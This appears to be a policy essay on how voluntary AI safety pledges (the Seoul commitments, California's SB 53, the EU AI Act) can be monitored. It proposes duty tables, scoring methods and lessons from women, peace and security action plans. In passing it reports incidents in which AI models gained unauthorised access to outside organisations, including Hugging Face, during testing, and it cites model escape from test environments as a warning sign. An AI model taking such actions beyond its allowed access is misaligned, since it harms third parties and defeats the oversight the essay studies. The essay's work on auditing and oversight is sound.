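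In August 2026, within weeks of gaining its powers, the AI Office sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). In October it followed up with OpenAI and with Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

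Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office questioned the two companies because it judged the documents they had disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. Stanford's index team, the British parliamentarians and GAPS had also received insufficient information from a company or government, but they could only ask again, whereas the AI Office can fine a company that doesn't answer.

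Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

It is unclear whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the companies might still have failed in their duty to assess risks, even during internal research, but legal experts had questioned that reading of the Act in October. If the experts are right, European law has the same gap as California's, which matters because some of the most dangerous behaviour may occur before a model is released. The Seoul promise would then be broader than either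 law, because it covers developing a model as well as deploying it.

Enforcement also depends on staff and politics. The AI Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if these fail. The Next Web reports that Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July. A large fine on an American AI company could provoke the same reaction.

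### Does legal risk make companies promise less?

A company that promises to pause at a certain threshold can be penalised in California if it carries on. It runs much less risk if it promises only to consider a pause. Since SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the promise, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise as little as possible, in loose wording. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex depended on an ambiguity, which gives other companies a reason to keep their own frameworks ambiguous.

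In July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, the Future of Life Institute reported that four leading companies had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. That finding fits this argument, but the institute did not establish why the companies had retreated, and some of the changes came too early for SB 53 to be the obvious cause. Meta and Google wrote exceptions into their frameworks in February 2025, and OpenAI loosened its own that April, months before Newsom signed the law.

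The dates don't rule out legal caution, because the EU had adopted its AI Act in 2024 and companies could anticipate its effects. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty first. This is direct evidence that a company can decline a promise because of the law, though Meta also objected that the code went beyond what the Act required. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cited competitors to explain their own retreats. A company might not admit to a legal motive, but competition is a believable one, and it would affect them with or without SB 53.

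California's penalty also seems too small to explain much. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company that can face it, and far less for the leading developers. A lawsuit over deceptive safety claims could cost more, and companies would face that risk even if California repealed SB 53.

However, the Future of Life Institute found that five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Law may be making frameworks longer while companies remove the firmest promises from them. To test this, researchers could apply the same criteria to frameworks from before and after September 2025, and compare companies above and below California's revenue threshold. If companies above the threshold dropped more of their firm promises than those below it, that would support the argument that legal duties discourage firm promises.

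Legislators can reduce the problem by not relying entirely on what companies choose to promise. Under the EU's approach, a company gains little by weakening its framework, because it still has to address the risk. But officials then have to judge whether a safeguard is good enough, which is much harder than checking whether a company kept its promises.

### Are pledges mainly a draft for law?

SB 53 is the most direct evidence for this view, because the legislators who wrote it cited the voluntary frameworks and made them compulsory. The frameworks gave legislators a format that companies already used, which probably made the law easier to pass. The companies that made the 2023 White House commitments had expected regulation to replace those commitments.

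But legislators made only some of the voluntary promises compulsory. California required every large developer to publish a framework, as companies had promised in Seoul, but let each company set its own rules in that framework for holding back dangerous models. Congress had similarly required a strategy on women, peace and security but only encouraged most of what the strategy was meant to achieve. In each case the weaker wording helped the bill pass.

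Voluntary arrangements have also continued alongside the law. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reported that formal investigations were increasing just as companies began to adopt the safety accord they had signed with the White House in September 2026. The accord includes independent audits, which California's legislators had removed from SB 53. METR could read Anthropic's unpublished data only because the company agreed, and SB 53 gives outside reviewers no right to the same access.

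## How should AI pledges be monitored, and where does the comparison fail?

At Seoul, companies promised more on holding back dangerous models than California's law requires. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Monitors could check that promise mostly through other commitments in the same document. According to AGORA's copy of the text, companies said they would monitor how close each model comes to a threshold and share with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, details they could not publish. Outsiders would need those details to check the whole promise.

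### Five duties behind one promise

The promise contains at least five duties that a monitor could check separately. The tables below are adapted from a form in the Institute for Inclusive Security's *National Action Plan Monitoring and Evaluation Guide* (2014), on which governments are meant to record a baseline, a data source, a schedule and a responsible person for every indicator.

| Duty | Indicator | Baseline | Public or confidential |
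|---|---|---|---|
| Set a limit | The framework has a threshold that outsiders could test, and a promise to stop there | The framework in force when the company signed, if any | Public |
| Test | Share of models tested against the thresholds before first use | The same share in the year before signing | Public for released models, confidential for internal ones |
| Keep safeguards running | Share of a model's use that the required safeguards cover | Coverage at the first review | Confidential, with a public summary |
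| Hold back | For each model that reaches a threshold, proof that the company stopped or first brought the risk down | What the company did with earlier models that had similar test results | Confidential, but the decision becomes public |
| Disclose | Days between a missed duty and the company's report of it | The delay for earlier misses | Public, with confidential details |

The second table covers the checking.

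| Duty | Evidence | Who checks, and when | If the company misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a limit | Current and archived frameworks | Any outside group, at every revision | The group publishes the old and new wording side by side |
| Test | Test records and a list of every model in use | An evaluation firm, before each release or major internal use | The company delays the release or internal use |
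| Keep safeguards running | Randomly sampled system logs | Software continuously, and reviewers once a year | The company has a fixed time to repair the gap, then restricts the model |
| Hold back | Test results, the signed decision and staff interviews | Two reviewers, whenever a model comes near a threshold | Reviewers tell the board and the home government at once, and publish that a breach occurred |
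| Disclose | Incident records, staff reports and press coverage | Reviewers, yearly and after any serious incident | Reviewers announce the miss themselves |

Anyone can already check the first duty, and Anthropic's case shows why the baseline has to stay fixed. When Anthropic signed at Seoul, its policy implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, except in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the company later widened the exception to cover cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by July. A monitor who compared July's version only with May's would miss that the commitment had been weakened. Anthropic did explain its reasons, as the Seoul text requires,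 so the monitor should record "weakened, with reasons" rather than just "broken".

Checking compliance with the second duty requires knowing about every model. A hypothetical company tests four models before releasing them. It also uses two models only internally, and tests one on time and the other late. Its compliance rate is 100 percent based on public evidence, but 83 percent (five out of six) when all its models are counted.

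The duty to hold back is the hardest to check because it may never arise. If no model reaches a threshold, the company has neither kept the promise nor broken it, and a monitor should record "not tested". Williams and Freund also point out that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold reached, since doing so could force it to pause or pay for costly safeguards. Reviewers should therefore look at models that come close to a threshold and judge for themselves whether those models have crossed it. They could also ask the company to rehearse a halt once a year, to see who can order one and how long it takes.

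AI evaluation firms and big accounting firms would review compliance better together than either would alone. In their paper on compliance reviews, Homewood and colleagues rate AI evaluation firms highly on technical knowledge but find that they have no experience of compliance reviews, while the big accounting firms have the opposite strengths. A reviewer who hopes for repeat business may be too lenient, so somebody other than the company should appoint both. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a permanent secretariat that would follow up on company commitments between AI summits. The secretariat could also appoint the reviewers.

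Companies have not agreed to the penalties in the second table. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company decide, before a review, which failures would delay which actions. Otherwise it will be tempted to call any failure minor once a launch date is near.

A company with a reckless threshold could still pass every check, because compliance reviewers don't judge whether its rules are good enough. Governments would have to judge the thresholds themselves or appoint someone who can.

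### What the WPS record supports

Trojanowska, Lee-Koo and Johnson, in *National Action Plans on Women, Peace and Security*, compared 17 plans from eight countries. They concluded that the main failure of most plans was that nobody knew how they affected women and girls. This is a good reason to collect baselines, but it doesn't show that governments behave better when they have them. Much of the WPS record is similarly limited, and is more useful for identifying measurements that mislead than ones that change conduct.

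| Design choice | WPS finding behind it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A failed check delays the release | The UN Peacebuilding Fund met the target it could enforce by refusing projects, and missed one it could not | Fairly strong, though from a single fund |
| Each duty has its own indicator and date | Women's share of UN police rose after the UN set separate, dated targets | Moderate at best, because training and money came too |
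| A fixed, published baseline | Trojanowska and colleagues could not establish most plans' effects; Britain kept its baseline study private | Strong on detecting change, weak on causing it |
| Measure coverage, not activity | The UN replaced a measure of whether courts protected witnesses with hours of training | Strong that activity counts can mislead |
| Reviewers see confidential records | British MPs obtained facts about the national plan that campaigners could not | Moderate for finding facts, weak for changing conduct |
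| Someone else appoints and pays reviewers | Governments funded the British and Australian groups that monitored them | Weak: it shows a conflict of interest, not biased findings |
| A separate grade for missing evidence | Australian campaigners separated "no action" from "insufficient information" | Weak: a sensible practice whose effects nobody tested |

### Why one score misleads

As an invented example, suppose twenty signatories each have these five duties, which makes 100 pairs of a company and a duty. Companies have published evidence for 60 pairs. For 25 of those 60, outsiders have seen further evidence and confirmed that the company kept its promise. In 10 of those 25, the company's conduct differs from the baseline.

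A journalist could truthfully report that companies had documented 60 percent of their duties, or that only 10 percent showed any change. Averaging the three figures is even more misleading, as a second invented industry shows.

| | First industry | Second industry |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | 60 | 35 |
| Verified by outsiders | 25 | 35 |
| Different from the baseline | 10 | 25 |
| Average | 31.7 | 31.7 |

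Companies in the first industry published a great deal that nobody checked. Companies in the second published less, but outsiders confirmed all of it and most of it was new. The two industries have the same average, but the first needs reviewers and the second needs more companies to take part.

Each figure measures something different, so a low one doesn't cancel a high one. The companies' claims may be true for all 35 pairs that they documented but outsiders did not verify. The 15 verified pairs that match the baseline aren't necessarily failures either, because a company may have tested its models carefully before it signed, and the pledge may have kept it from stopping. The pledge also may not have caused the 10 changes. In practice, some pairs will be verified but not documented, such as when a company shows a security measure to reviewers but has good reason not to publish it.

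The monitor should exclude duties that don't apply from the calculation. The Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signatory without such a model has nothing to test or hold back, though it still promised to publish a framework. If 20 of the 40 undocumented pairs in the first industry don't apply, 80 pairs remain. Of these, companies have documented 75 percent, outsiders have verified 31 percent, and 12.5 percent differ from the baseline. Giving companies automatic points for the 20 pairs instead, as Wang and colleagues did, would raise the documented share to 80 percent. The monitor should decide which duties apply before scoring and list every exclusion, or companies will claim that inconvenient duties don't apply to them.

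Missing data should stay in the calculation as "unknown". Suppose outsiders checked five more of the 80 pairs and found that the company had broken its promise. They have now confirmed 25, refuted five and left 50 unchecked:

lowest possible share kept = 25 ÷ 80 = 31 percent

highest possible share kept = (25 + 50) ÷ 80 = 94 percent

The range is wide, but it accurately reflects what the monitor knows. Reporting only that companies passed 25 of 30 checks, or 83 percent, could mislead because companies that let reviewers in are probably not typical. The monitor should treat missing baselines the same way. If only 40 of the 80 pairs have one, it should report that 10 of those 40 changed and that the other 40 are unknown.

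### Companies compete, while states report to peers

A company that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival that releases one, whereas a government that appoints more women to its peace delegations loses nothing if its neighbour does not. Anthropic cited this risk when it dropped its pause pledge, and Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

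Peer pressure may lead a government to write a plan when others publish theirs, but it can also give an AI company an excuse to weaken its pledges when others do. The Institute for Inclusive Security's advice to set "realistic and feasible targets" also suits AI pledges poorly. It makes sense for recruiting police officers, but a company that sets only the safety limits it is sure to meet can set them so high that they don't restrict what it does.

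The lesson about refusing approval before a decision is made still applies to AI pledges, and competition makes it more important. Verification also has a use for AI that it hardly had for WPS. When companies make their safeguards depend on what rivals do, each needs to know whether the others are keeping theirs. Homewood and colleagues list this as a benefit of outside reviews. A reviewer could confirm that a rival's safeguards exist without revealing how they work.

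Governments also hide information, as Britain did with its baseline study, so secrecy is a smaller difference than it first appears. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026), what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. Shadow reports built on public documents will therefore miss more in AI than they did in WPS.

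### Models change faster than action plans

A national action plan often runs for four or five years, so a yearly report can still influence it. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change.

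*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* assumes that most AI progress comes in big jumps every one to two years, which would allow lighter monitoring. That assumption no longer looks safe when OpenAI can replace a shelved model within about two months.

Fixed baselines and named owners still work despite this difference, but a yearly report card no longer works as the main tool. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after a release or serious incident and automated monitoring for everything else. The second table follows that approach. Continuous checks would have been the most useful kind for detecting Anthropic's missing biological-weapons filters, because a yearly review could have ended before the gap began.

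### Twenty signatories are too few for statistics

More than 110 states have written national action plans, but only 20 companies have signed the Seoul commitments, including those that joined after the summit. With so few signatories, one company changes any percentage by five points, and a merger or a failed start-up could look like a trend. Twenty companies are also too few for the kind of study Kelley and Simmons did on governments and human trafficking.

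A monitor could still make comparisons within one company by testing whether it fulfilled more of the duties that reviewers checked than of those they did not. The Peacebuilding Fund's two targets allowed a similar comparison inside a single organisation. Even this comparison could be biased, because reviewers may have chosen the duties that were easiest to check.

A small group also lets monitors study every member closely. METR's investigation of AI-driven research at Anthropic took roughly 28 person-weeks. The same effort at all twelve signatories with a framework would take about 335 person-weeks, or seven person-years. Governments or the industry could afford that, though METR examined only one threshold and experienced reviewers are scarce.

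### Nobody can wait to count catastrophes

WPS monitors could count women in peace talks and, less reliably, victims of sexual violence. The Seoul promise concerns events that monitors hope never to count even once, and a clean record proves surprisingly little. Suppose twenty companies each go three years without causing a catastrophe, which makes 60 company-years. If each company had a constant 4.9 percent chance of causing one every year, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record would be:

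0.951⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

Three years without a catastrophe at twenty companies would rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, only yearly risks above about 5 percent per company. A 5 percent risk at each company would still mean one expected catastrophe a year, which nobody would regard as safe.

The advice to measure outcomes instead of outputs therefore applies only in part to AI pledges. Monitors have to use earlier warning signs, such as how close a model came to a threshold, how long a safeguard was off, and whether a model escaped its test environment. They also have to argue that each sign is linked to the harm, because they can't measure that link directly in time.

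As with reports of sexual violence, a rise in warning signs can mean that detection has improved, so it would help to record who found each one. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public learned of that summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This slightly overstates OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion itself, but a failure with no outside victim could easily have stayed secret. If companies found nearly all the known failures and outsiders found almost none, the outsiders probably can't see enough of what the companies do.

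### AI monitors need the companies' permission

British campaigners also depended on access to officials, but without it they could still count the women in public posts, and MPs could question ministers. Monitors of AI companies have fewer alternatives when a company refuses access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers investigating the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public.

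The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed editorial independence for outside evaluators in September 2026. But Reuters found the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, partly because they feared reviewers would take secrets to competitors. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes both companies' replies. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports and usually removed only secret details.

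Government bodies can face the same problem. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Testing there was voluntary, so the institute could not require it.

The WPS lesson that still applies to AI pledges is to agree on the monitor's rights to information before anyone knows what the monitor will find. For the Seoul promise, companies could all sign one standard contract covering access, redactions and publication, so that none could seek out a more lenient reviewer. Reviewers should also be free to publish any refusal by a company.

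The access a reviewer needs most depends on what they are checking. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of a model's internals they could see, how many questions they could ask it and how large they were. More questions and larger auditors helped more than greater internal access when the task was to estimate whether a model treated two groups differently. But internal access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had secretly substituted one answer for another. These were simulations, many of them on very simple models, so they don't establish what a reviewer would need at OpenAI. They do suggest that a company can't always make up for withholding internal access by allowing more tests, especially if the reviewer has to check the company's honesty.

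Even auditors with good access can't yet rule out serious deception by a company. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Ruling out such deception would require an audit at the fourth level, which nobody can carry out yet.

### Better monitoring or binding rules?

One argument for monitoring is that companies could adopt the five duties without waiting for a legislature, and the same reviewers could cover companies based in different countries. Monitoring would also help prepare for a law. Tech Policy Press published an argument that real enforcement is lacking if the only experts able to audit AI systems work for the companies. Passing a law wouldn't by itself supply independent auditors, but several years of outside reviews would train them. And if some companies are keeping their promises, only verification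 lets customers and governments tell which ones.

The main argument for going straight to binding rules is competition. Better measurement can show that a company has abandoned a pledge, but it can't make up for the business the company would lose by keeping the pledge. A rule that applies to every company can remove much of that disadvantage. Anthropic writes that third parties should probably govern all the relevant developers, possibly through national regulation. Williams and Freund reply that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should push harder for such rules. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want outside scrutiny of the most capable models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Monitoring may also delay a law if politicians take a well-run voluntary scheme as proof that they needn't act.

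Binding rules also have problems. Legislators may require only more documents, as Congress mostly did for women, peace and security, and a national law does little about foreign rivals. Regulators also need to be independent of politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House asked staff at the US government's AI testing centre to report to it informally, which raised doubts about their independence.

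The case for law is stronger for the duty to hold back a dangerous model, because companies have already said why they won't keep that promise alone, and no indicator will change their reason. Monitoring is more likely to work for the other four duties, since testing models, maintaining safeguards and admitting failures cost a company much less than giving up a release. Funders of monitoring should therefore spend less on scoring published documents and more on confidential checks that a regulator could later take over.
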